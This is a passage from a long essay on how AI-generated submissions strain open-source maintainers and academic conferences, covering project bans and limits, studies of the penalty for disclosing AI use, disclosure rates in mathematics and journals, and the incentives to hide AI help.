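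The first two rules mention AI, but the last is mostly about whether anyone knows the contributor. Newcomers must make a little effort before they take up a reviewer's time, which restores some of the old obstacle. Writing a page in one's own words takes much less work than writing a good patch, though, and anyone who has a chatbot write the page may not be caught.

In January 2026, the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws, which removed an incentive to submit false ones. The scheme had started in 2019 and uncovered 87 real flaws at a cost of over $100,000. Then people began sending in flaws that AI had invented, including one in a function that didn't exist. The share of reports that were valid fell from about one in six to below one in twenty in 2025. The project later returned to HackerOne, the site that had run the scheme, under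 terms that take account of reporters' reputations, and codenote reports that the flood of reports visibly subsided.

This is encouraging, but curl changed several things within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much ending the payments helped. Ending them may also have discouraged some honest researchers.

Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing software tldraw, went further and began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders. He had noticed that his own AI tool was posting rough descriptions of problems, which strangers then fed to their AI tools to produce misguided fixes. He asked why he should have other people write code if writing it was now the easiest part.

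Limits on strangers can miss large submissions from established contributors. At Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, a member of the project's technical committee submitted a pull request of 19,000 lines that he had generated with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 95 hours to read it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that the pull request prompted more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Vouching wouldn't have helped, since everybody already knew the author, but a rule requiring approval before anyone writes a large change might have.

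### How common the bans are

Three surveys suggest that bans are a minority choice among projects with rules on AI. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, started with 32 organisations and grew as readers pointed out others. Yang and colleagues searched the 800 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, then followed links from the rules they found. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked for policies in 1,000 popular GitHub projects.

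| Survey | Sample | Allow AI | Prohibit or discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | 72 formal policies from 87 organisations | Most | A minority |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 projects and communities with AI rules | 40 with special conditions, 13 under ordinary quality rules | 14 |
| Hora and Robbes | 118 policies from 1,000 projects | 60 welcome it, 32 permit it | 26 |

Only Hora and Robbes give any idea of how common such rules are. They found no AI policy in 882 of their 1,000 projects, and fewer than 3% of the projects openly discouraged AI. Of the 118 policies they did find, 88 required a person to oversee the contribution and 60 required disclosure. These figures may not hold for less popular projects.

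The surveys also suggest that reviewers' time is now a bigger concern than copyright in most projects. RedMonk found that code quality and the burden on reviewers were the main concerns in most policies, and that bans, once concentrated in operating systems and similar low-level software, had spread to desktop programs and games. Another catalogue, Open Source Says No, listed 22 projects with bans on 11 November 2026. One of them, a collection of small code libraries called stb, bans even bug reports that AI has helped to analyse.

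### A conference with too many papers

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the same problem while selecting papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to assess, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of those at once, but the other half were harder to spot.

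One submission received good scores from experts who had read its first few pages, but its later proofs turned out to have no substance. SODA promises to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, and the committee decides whether to read the rest. That was a reasonable way to save time when someone who wrote ten careful pages had probably taken care over the proofs too.

Another paper was written entirely by a language model, and the people who submitted it admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, and they also planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. The referees' unpaid work was wasted and also taken for someone else's product, apparently without their consent.

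Kretschmer suspects that AI-produced papers explain the overall increase, and his numbers are consistent with that. If submissions were 50% above expectation, a third were extra, which would be 14 in a pile of 42. But this is one person's pile, and the papers were anonymous, so he couldn't see who had written them. SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but the rule was so vague that he considers it almost useless, and authors who broke it were rarely punished.

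The chairs of a workshop on how AI models work internally report similar trouble in *An analysis of AI generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. Submissions more than doubled in seven months, and the chairs often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. The problem evidently varies by field. In March 2026, Mae Milano wrote in *AI-generated conference submissions* that she was on three of the four committees choosing papers for a programming languages journal that year and didn't feel overwhelmed by AI papers at all. She also defended undergraduates who had recently become enthusiastic about both programming languages and AI.

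Some organisers have responded by restricting the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate with AI. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires position papers, which argue for an opinion, to be substantially written by people. Authors may use AI in their research and for copy-editing. Reviewers must promise not to write their reviews with AI, so authors and reviewers both agree to spend some of their own time. The main programme has a different rule.

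arXiv, the website where most mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, made a similar change in October 2025. Its computer science section stopped taking position papers and review articles, which summarise other people's research, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. AI had made such papers quick to write, and the volunteers who screen submissions couldn't keep up. arXiv doesn't ban AI-assisted research papers. Since 2023 it has told authors to report significant use of AI text tools and to take full responsibility for the contents, and it doesn't allow them to list such a tool as an author. Many newcomers also need an endorsement from an established author, a requirement much older than ChatGPT that works rather like Ghostty's vouching.

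### Would limits that ignore AI do as well?

The obvious objection to a ban is that it also keeps out careful people. The researcher Joshua Rogers used an AI tool to find more than 100 real bugs in curl that other automatic tools had missed. If curl's maintainers had refused AI-assisted reports, users would have had those bugs for longer. Refusing bug reports seems harder to justify than refusing code, because a project can write its own fix but can't fix a problem it doesn't know about.

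Zig's ban is a less clear example. The makers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI to help write a patch that improved Zig's compiler, but didn't offer it to the project because of the ban. Willison notes that a Zig developer explained the team would have refused the patch anyway, because it had implications for the language itself.

Bans are also hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably prove that AI wrote a patch. Linus Torvalds argued that careless contributors ignore such rules. He later called a ban "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

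Cro thinks people who make this objection have missed the point of Zig's ban. The ban is meant to help the team choose which contributors to invest in, which it can do without detecting every AI-written line. Someone who hides their use of AI may get a patch accepted, but will probably struggle in the discussions that follow. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, adds that such policies are meant to shape social norms. That is a reasonable defence, since plenty of people follow rules that nobody enforces. But norms mainly affect people who care what a project's maintainers think, so they probably have little effect on those who send 120 reports in a few minutes.

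In the 20-hour example, the effect of a ban on AI depends on who obeys it. Suppose the hundred poor submissions come from 20 careless people who send five each, and four of the ten good contributors use AI carefully. If the project bans AI, those four obey and leave, but only half of the careless people do. Alternatively, the project could limit each newcomer to one submission a week and have no rule about AI.

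| Rule | Good submissions | Poor submissions | Hours needed | Good ones reviewed in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 65 | About 3 |
| Ban on AI | 6 | 50 | 34 | 3 or 4 |
| One a week per newcomer | 10 | 20 | 25 | 8 |

These figures are invented, and a ban would work better if more of the careless people obeyed it. A ban might also save time by letting reviewers close a suspicious submission without explaining why. If turning down a poor submission took six minutes instead of thirty, the volunteers could review all six remaining good ones with hours to spare. But if they closed poor submissions just as quickly without a ban, they could review eight of the original ten good ones. Most of the saving comes from not having to argue, and a project can allow that whatever tools people use. Oh My Zsh, a popular add-on for the command line, takes roughly this approach. Its developers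 say they are interested in accountability, not in "policing tooling".

General limits have drawbacks too. Hora and Robbes warn that such limits may obstruct legitimate contributors. Vouching favours people who already know someone, and people can get around limits by opening extra accounts. Defenders of bans can fairly ask why careful newcomers who don't use AI should have to wait because strangers misused it.

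The best rule therefore depends on the reason for having one. For a project whose only problem is too many submissions, limits on their number and on large changes seem better than a ban, because they restrict what takes up reviewers' time. Such limits help much less at a project like Zig, whose developers want to spend their time teaching people, since one AI-written patch a week from each newcomer would still be a poor use of that time. They also don't address the worry about licensing, because a single copied passage can cause trouble.

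Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, pointed out that the reason for the rule also determines who should be able to grant exceptions. Bonzini's proposal let individual maintainers accept AI code that the general rule excluded. Maydell thought this made sense if the concern was the burden of review, since a maintainer can choose to take on extra work. But if the concern was that the project might one day have to remove copied code, he thought one maintainer shouldn't be able to accept that risk for everyone.

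The whole argument would weaken if checking took as little effort as writing. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that Linux developers already use AI from Meta in code review. But better AI has so far made the reviewers' problem worse in one respect at QEMU, where Bennée reports that careless bug reports have become harder to recognise.

### Projects that changed their rules

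QEMU is the clearest case of a project loosening its ban on AI-generated code as the tools improved. Bonzini argued in May that a complete ban had been easy to defend while AI output was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify. He pointed out that projects accepting AI code hadn't run into serious legal trouble. He proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. If any of these contributions turned out to contain copied code, the project could remove them fairly easily.

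The developers disagreed about the documentation part. Maydell pointed out that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers can catch mistakes in documentation. He also wanted documentation to record what the programmers had intended, which an AI system can't recover just by describing the code. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is extremely helpful to people who aren't native speakers of English.

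QEMU replaced its complete ban in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit some AI-generated code if they label it and take responsibility for it. The developers have put off a decision on large changes. Libreboot, which makes software that starts a computer, had dropped its own complete ban in November. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) says the project still aims to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary.

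Other projects have become stricter. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tightened their rules about once a month over the winter, and in March 2026 they limited new contributors to one open pull request. In the autumn, nyalldawson, a developer of the mapping program QGIS, proposed a strict ban on AI contributions (*Add QEP428*). Better tools can make a contributor's code more acceptable, but they can also make it easier for other people to submit more code.

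QEMU's new rules deal with both effects. Small pieces of AI-generated code are now welcome, but a person must send every pull request, bug report and message to the maintainers. That person may use AI to correct the grammar of a message but not to write it.

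## Whether people rate the same work lower when told AI helped

Contributors to QEMU now have to label AI-generated code, and many journals and conferences ask for something similar. People who comply may fear that readers will rate their work lower because of the label alone. Researchers call it a disclosure penalty when people rate the same work, or its maker, lower once they know about the AI. Studies of poems, songs and computer code have usually found a penalty, though it is mostly small and some groups show none.

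### One text, two labels

To measure the penalty, researchers show everyone the same work and decide at random what to tell each person about how it was made. Suppose 200 people read the essay against closing the library. The researchers tell 100 of them that a person wrote it alone and the other 100 that a person wrote it with AI. Since everyone read the same essay and only chance decided who saw which label, a clear gap between the two groups' average ratings must come from the label.

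Researchers often divide this gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary, and call the result d. A d of 0.3 is modest: if one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would have given the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

In a blind comparison, readers choose the better of two texts, one by a person and one by an AI system, without knowing which is which. This measures what they think of the writing, but it can't show how a label would affect their judgment.

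### Stories and poems

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and were told either that an AI model had written it or that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

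The researchers tried several ways to shrink the penalty, but none worked reliably. They switched between first and third person and replaced human characters with animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and had others first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. They also gave the AI a name and a gender, and described it as a tool that a person had used. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not when the researchers repeated it. Humanising the AI increased the penalty in one experiment and made no difference in later ones.

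In the final experiment, 1,572 participants read winning stories from a competition held between 2018 and 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. The AI label lowered the appeal of these stories too, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on drawing attention to faults in ChatGPT's stories. The drop was almost exactly the same whether the label said that AI had written the story or had only helped a person to write it.

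That is discouraging for the novelist who only asks a chatbot what sailors call a particular rope. But the label didn't specify how much the AI had done. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) gave its readers more detail, for instance that ChatGPT had generated a draft and the writer had then prompted it to make improvements. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, summarise the research as showing that readers mark down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. Readers may therefore mark an honest writer down less for a precise disclosure than for a vague one.

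The 16 experiments tested only paid volunteers reading short texts online, and not every experiment found lower ratings on every measure. They ended in June 2024, when AI wrote less well than it does now.

### Without the label

Readers who don't know where a text came from often like AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models got the same instructions and examples. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage in each pair. In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

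The table gives the results for writing quality as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means readers preferred the AI passage. Odds ratios make preferences look stronger than they are, so the brackets show roughly how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | ChatGPT trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
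| General readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The trained writers went from clearly preferring human passages to slightly preferring AI ones, and general readers preferred the AI passages in both rounds. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages to the human ones.

A preference for a 450-word passage is weak evidence of how readers would judge a whole novel. The instructions also described in detail what should happen in each passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that many had no firm view. However, the models are now old, and today's would probably do better.

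These results are compatible with a disclosure penalty, since a reader can prefer an AI passage without knowing its origin and like it less after learning that AI wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they can't tell whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they were labeled as AI.

A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), describes interviews with writers who had just discovered that they preferred AI passages. Many responded that the value of writing lies in process and intention instead of in the quality of the text. They may always have cared about both, and had no need to separate them while every good passage they read came from a person. One could also say that they changed their standard after AI passages met it.

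### Songs and videos

The results for music are more mixed. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies, some of which used identical recordings with different labels. In one, 120 people watched classical piano performances and liked them less when they believed that an AI piano was playing by itself. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs. The AI label made no difference to most of their ratings and slightly raised those for positive emotion. A third project found a clearer penalty for classical music than for electronic music, perhaps because listeners already expect machines to play a large part in the latter.

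The size of a penalty also depends on the comparison. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) gave listeners music labelled as AI, labelled as a soundtrack, or not labelled. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. Because liking was almost the same with the AI label as with no label, the gap between the two labels looks more like a bonus for soundtracks than a penalty for AI. However, listeners given no label might have suspected AI anyway and rated the music lower for it.

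Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, measured whether listeners imagined a story while hearing music, rather than how much they liked it. They played 300 Americans one-minute piano pieces, some by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and some by an AI system that imitated them, and labelled each piece at random as human or AI. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI. Who had actually composed the piece made no clear difference. Listeners also perceived less intent to express something in the pieces labelled as AI. The effect is small, and two earlier studies by the same researchers, which used longer descriptions but had fewer participants or pieces, mostly found no significant effect.

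No similar experiment seems to exist for feature films. The nearest is *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, in which an AI label made videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change whether viewers trusted them or meant to share them.

Readers may not penalize arguments either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about public policy shifted readers' views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with an AI label shifted them about one point less than messages with a human label, a difference that could be due to chance. About 95% of the readers shown the AI label believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. An essay against closing the library might therefore persuade as many people with an honest label as without one.

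### Colleagues and their code

At work, people judge one another as well as the work, and the penalty for using AI is often larger when they judge the person. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of imaginary employees. They rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from a colleague or no help at all. In another, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either.

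The penalty disappeared when the job suited AI. Participants even thought AI users slightly better qualified for a digital task such as sending personalised emails. These experiments are a limited test of how people judge finished work, because the participants read about strangers and saw nothing the strangers had made.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 of their experiments. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People lost others' trust even if they said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had checked the result. They lost more if somebody else revealed their AI use.

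*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports a study in which Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu had 1,026 software engineers at a large technology company review identical Python code. Each engineer believed that a man or a woman had written the code, with or without AI. Believing that the author had used AI lowered the engineers' rating of the author's competence from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale (d = 0.31). The average ratings of the code itself were 7.02 and 6.90, too close to count as a real difference.

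Women lost twice as much as men, 0.83 points against 0.41. Reviewers who used AI themselves imposed no significant penalty, while the rest took off 0.90 points on average. Men who didn't use AI were the harshest and took 1.79 points off women who did. The published averages suggest that male authors received a smaller penalty, although Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that they received none. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that older workers also suffered a larger penalty.

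Other evidence on women is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment with two identical AI-made résumés, one for Emily Clarke and one for James Clarke. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted. But they knew AI had helped with both résumés, so the gap might come from a general distrust of women rather than from the use of AI. Reif and colleagues found that the gender of their imaginary employees made no difference.

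### Papers and proofs

No experiment seems to have tested whether mathematicians rate a proof lower when they learn that AI helped. Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether a statement about AI use changes a human referee's rating of a scientific paper.

One study tested this on AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside people. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the section that describes the use of AI. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings, but all six models gave lower ratings on average when the paper said that AI had done everything.

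That last statement was also the only one mentioning AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content. The models may have responded to that omission as much as to the AI use.

The nearest evidence for human readers comes from a study that Leysen and colleagues cite, in which machine-learning experts read three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

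A good experiment on proofs would be fairly easy to design. Experimenters could give referees the lemma about loops in networks, half with a sound proof and half with a proof that has a gap, and tell half of each group that AI wrote the proof. The label would be useful if it led referees to find the gap more often without making them reject the sound proof. If they rated both proofs lower but found the gap no more often, the label would only have made them harsher.

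### Whether the penalty is fading

The best evidence that the penalty can disappear comes from a study at Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each in October and November 2025. A line in the description said whether the code's author had used AI. Saying the author had used AI lowered their competence rating by 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and her colleagues found.

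Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code. At Gai's company, only 41% had tried the company's own AI assistant after a year. Since reviewers there who used AI also imposed no penalty, the two studies largely agree.

Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the line about AI. The engineers did react to the author's job title, which was displayed more prominently, and rated identical code lower when the listed author was a junior engineer. Butler and colleagues also note that their result comes from a single company where people are comfortable with AI, and may not hold elsewhere.

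Other findings suggest that familiarity with AI isn't enough to remove the penalty. Reimann says that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often, though he thinks the penalty for disclosure may fade. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for imaginary family doctors. They rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and younger people reacted more strongly than older ones. One might expect the opposite if only exposure to AI mattered. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, also reports that workers still penalise colleagues who are honest about using AI.

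These studies don't establish a trend, because they asked different people about different things. The creative writing experiments come closest, since they ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the penalty was still there at the end. The penalty probably weakens in jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, but poetry readers might continue to rate work lower for much longer when told AI helped.

### Bias, inference or values

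At least three things could explain a lower rating. The rater may be biased, letting the label change a judgement it has no bearing on. The rater may be making a reasonable inference, because AI use is some evidence of how much effort the person made, how skilled they are, or how likely the work is to contain unnoticed mistakes. Or the rater may value something that AI-made work lacks, such as a person who meant what it says. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main results.

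| Result | Bias | Inference | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers seem less competent, but their code doesn't seem worse | Possible | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Women lose twice as much as men | Fits well | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| The penalty disappears for tasks that suit AI | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Stories lose appeal after people have read them | Fits | Fits in part | Fits |
| Listeners imagine fewer stories | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits well |
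| Reviewers who use AI impose no penalty | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The engineers' ratings look like a sensible inference. Someone who has read the code can judge it without being told whether AI helped, but the code is weaker evidence of its author's competence if AI may have written part of it. The earlier experiments on credit and blame are consistent with this. Reviewers thought a man had contributed only 40% of the AI-assisted code and a woman 35%, so a 9% cut in the competence rating seems quite mild.

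The same reasoning can't justify the larger penalty for women. Reviewers saw identical code and the same description of how its author had used AI, and their guesses about who had contributed how much didn't explain the gap. Some reviewers were evidently biased, judging women more harshly for the same behaviour.

Lower ratings for stories are harder to interpret. Readers know whether they enjoyed a story without seeing a label, so they can't be marking it down only because they suspect hidden faults. Whenever Raj and colleagues asked how authentic a piece seemed, differences in perceived authenticity accounted statistically for the lower ratings. But readers may call a story inauthentic because they disliked it. Even if they judge authenticity first, the result doesn't show whether they are prejudiced against machines or are missing something they have good reason to want.

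If readers want to hear from a person, an AI label should lower ratings of first-person writing more than third-person writing. The experiments didn't consistently find this. Readers know that the "I" in a poem is often invented, so the result is only weak evidence against the explanation from values, and a memoir would be a better test.

Other results support that explanation. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a University of Kent paper, reports that people criticised the use of AI for tasks that bind people together much more than for writing code or organising schedules. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, says that using AI for social tasks suggests you care less about the task "and what it represents". A widow might reasonably think this of someone who used AI to write her a letter of condolence. In one of the music studies that He and Sun review, the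 penalty was larger among listeners who regarded creativity as uniquely human. People disagree about whether that belief is a prejudice or a value, and rating studies can't settle the question.

Reviewers who use AI are more lenient, but that doesn't help to decide the question either, because they may know from experience how much work is left for the programmer, or they may be protecting their own reputations.

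A better experiment would vary effort and AI use separately. Researchers could tell readers that a writer spent either two hours or 40 hours on a story, with or without AI. If readers rated the 40-hour story the same whether or not the writer used AI, the penalty would mostly be about effort. For code, some reviewers could run a thorough set of tests before rating it. If only the reviewers who hadn't run the tests rated the AI code lower, they were probably worried about undetected bugs.

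### Whether the raters are wrong

Whether a penalty for AI help is a mistake depends on what people were rating. A reviewer who has fully checked the calendar fix would be wrong to call it worse code because of the label, but could reasonably conclude that it is weaker evidence of the programmer's skill. Similarly, a reader can enjoy a poem less after learning that nobody wrote it, but would be wrong to decide that its rhymes had become clumsier. In many experiments, people give only a general rating, such as appeal, which mixes these judgements together.

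People had written the prize-winning stories, so any reader who enjoyed them less was reacting to a false label. But readers had no reason to doubt the label, and the researchers had misled them about something they may have been entitled to care about.

Reviewers can avoid the clearest mistakes by rating the work before they learn about its author. Butler and colleagues ask which facts about authors a code-review tool should display. Hiding names and job titles seems an easy choice. Hiding AI use is harder to justify, because knowing which parts of a long patch AI wrote helps a reviewer decide where to look first. A tool could show that information while the reviewer looks for bugs and leave it off the form that rates the programmer, but the reviewer would still remember it.

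## Whether anyone can know that AI was used

In most of those experiments, the researchers decided what to tell people about a work's origin. Editors, juries and maintainers have to find out for themselves. They can ask the maker, run the work through a detector, or look at drafts and other records of how the maker produced it.

### What mathematicians declare

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), by Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University, covers all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv from 14 to 18 September in classical analysis and representation theory. Fifty-three declared that AI had helped with the mathematics, eight declared only other uses, such as language or figures, and six declared that no AI was used. The other 85 had no statement about AI use.

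If the declarations are true, AI helped with the mathematics in at least 35% of the papers. If it also did so in all 85 papers without a declaration, the share would be 91%. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low, but the declarations don't narrow the range. This is a good reason for his advice that authors who used no AI should say so.

He also wrote to every paper's authors, asking for a statement or commenting on the one they had. He received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used.

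Disclosure of AI use in mathematics is rising quickly. Abrishami put the share of preprints disclosing it at 25% in August. De Bie's figure for mid-September, which counts every kind of use, is 40%. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* These counts cover different samples, and they can't show how much of the rise comes from greater use and how much from greater openness.

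### Much lower rates in journals

Large studies of journal articles find far less disclosure, though they cover earlier years. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had rules on AI, and nearly all of those required disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could obtain, only 76 disclosed using AI to help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers from that period showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew about as fast in journals with rules as in those without.

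He and Bu may have missed some disclosures, because they counted only those in the methods and acknowledgements, and many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found a higher rate of 3.7% in a random sample of engineering articles from 2025, including some from subscription journals. Four in five of those disclosures came from one publisher. Engineers who publish there are unlikely to be that much more honest than others, so the way a publisher asks probably matters a great deal.

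Newspapers aren't much better than journals at disclosing AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed AI use.

Disclosure rates are much higher at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Both conferences have rules on disclosure. But the statements often leave out what readers want to know. Authors mostly disclosed polishing text and editing code, while 109 computer scientists who rated 21 research tasks thought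 disclosure mattered most for work such as generating data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses, especially if the AI did most of it.

### The case for requiring details

Kretschmer, who dealt with the AI-heavy submissions to SODA, wants journals and conferences to urgently require detailed disclosure. He points out that proofs protected mathematicians from the crisis in psychology and medicine, where many published results failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Mathematicians therefore never had to require training in research ethics. Huiberts adds that they didn't need to describe their methods either, because everybody used the same ones.

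Kretschmer was surprised by how many colleagues disagreed with him. Many want no change, and he answers that most of them don't realise how much AI-generated work conferences now receive. A harder objection to answer is that SODA already required disclosure and got very little information from it, though its rule was vague and rarely enforced. Even among well-meaning authors, few gave enough detail to be useful. He doesn't expect better rules to solve every problem, but he thinks authors who are unsure how much to disclose should say more than they need to.

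His essay's own disclosure, for example, names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what he used it for, including checking facts and finding words when he could remember only their definitions. De Bie similarly wants mathematicians to say which model they used, for which lemma, and whether it explored ideas, proved something or reviewed the result. He warns that "proofreading" could mean either checking the commas or checking the argument.

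Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against requiring authors to disclose AI use, although he requires it of his own students. He thinks the requirement burdens honest authors and doesn't stop dishonest ones from leaving the box unticked. Harlan Krumholz, who edits a leading cardiology journal, doesn't require AI disclosures, and Turner agrees with him that they don't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions. Both still want authors to describe any use of AI in the research itself. In mathematics, this exception would cover most of what Kretschmer wants to know, since finding a proof is the research.

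Turner also worries that disclosure makes reviewers suspicious. Li (2026) notes in *AI Disclosure Without Protection* that publishers and conferences give authors detailed duties but rarely tell reviewers how to interpret what authors disclose. Authors therefore can't easily predict how much disclosure will count against them.

### When hiding pays

Suppose an author loses d by disclosing AI use. If the author hides it, the journal discovers it with probability p and imposes a loss of L. The average loss from hiding is therefore pL, so a purely self-interested author discloses only when pL is greater than d.

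For example, suppose a published paper is worth 100 points to its author. An author who discloses AI use loses 6 points, close to the average percentage drop that Raj and colleagues measured for stories and poems. An author caught hiding it loses all 100. If the journal catches one in every 100 authors who hide AI use, they lose 1 point on average, so a self-interested author hides it. The table shows three ways to change this incentive.

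| Situation | d | p | L | pL | Better choice for the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1% | 100 | 1 | Hide |
| Smaller disclosure penalty | 0.5 | 1% | 100 | 1 | Disclose |
| Better detection | 6 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Disclose |
| Harsher punishment | 6 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Disclose |

At the starting point, the penalty falls mainly on people who are honest about using AI. If 100 authors all used AI in the same way and half of them disclosed it, those who disclosed it would lose 300 points in total, while those who didn't would expect to lose 50.

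Harsher punishment is dangerous when accusations can be wrong. Suppose the journal also wrongly accuses one in 100 authors who never used AI. If L is 1,000, an author who never used AI can expect to lose 10 points on average. Such an author would do better to confess falsely to using it and lose 6.

Real authors aren't this calculating. Fifty-three of De Bie's papers declared mathematical help when there was little chance of anyone finding out. Some authors presumably dislike deceiving their readers, and others may think disclosure does them no harm. Silence can also hurt them. In a study that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, readers speculated about where a text had come from when it had no disclosure, and trusted it more when it had one.

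But the penalty does seem to discourage some mathematicians from disclosing their AI use. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because people might judge them for it. Tao says mathematicians must avoid "at all costs" a situation in which authors hide their AI use to escape their peers' criticism.

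Springer has told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Authors who could once have said nothing will then have to tell the truth or lie, and many people find lying harder than leaving something out. The requirement won't make hidden use any easier to discover. But if most authors then admit to using AI, each admission should also attract less attention, so d may fall.

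### How detectors work

Better detectors would raise p. A detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, the detector makes fewer false accusations but misses more AI text.

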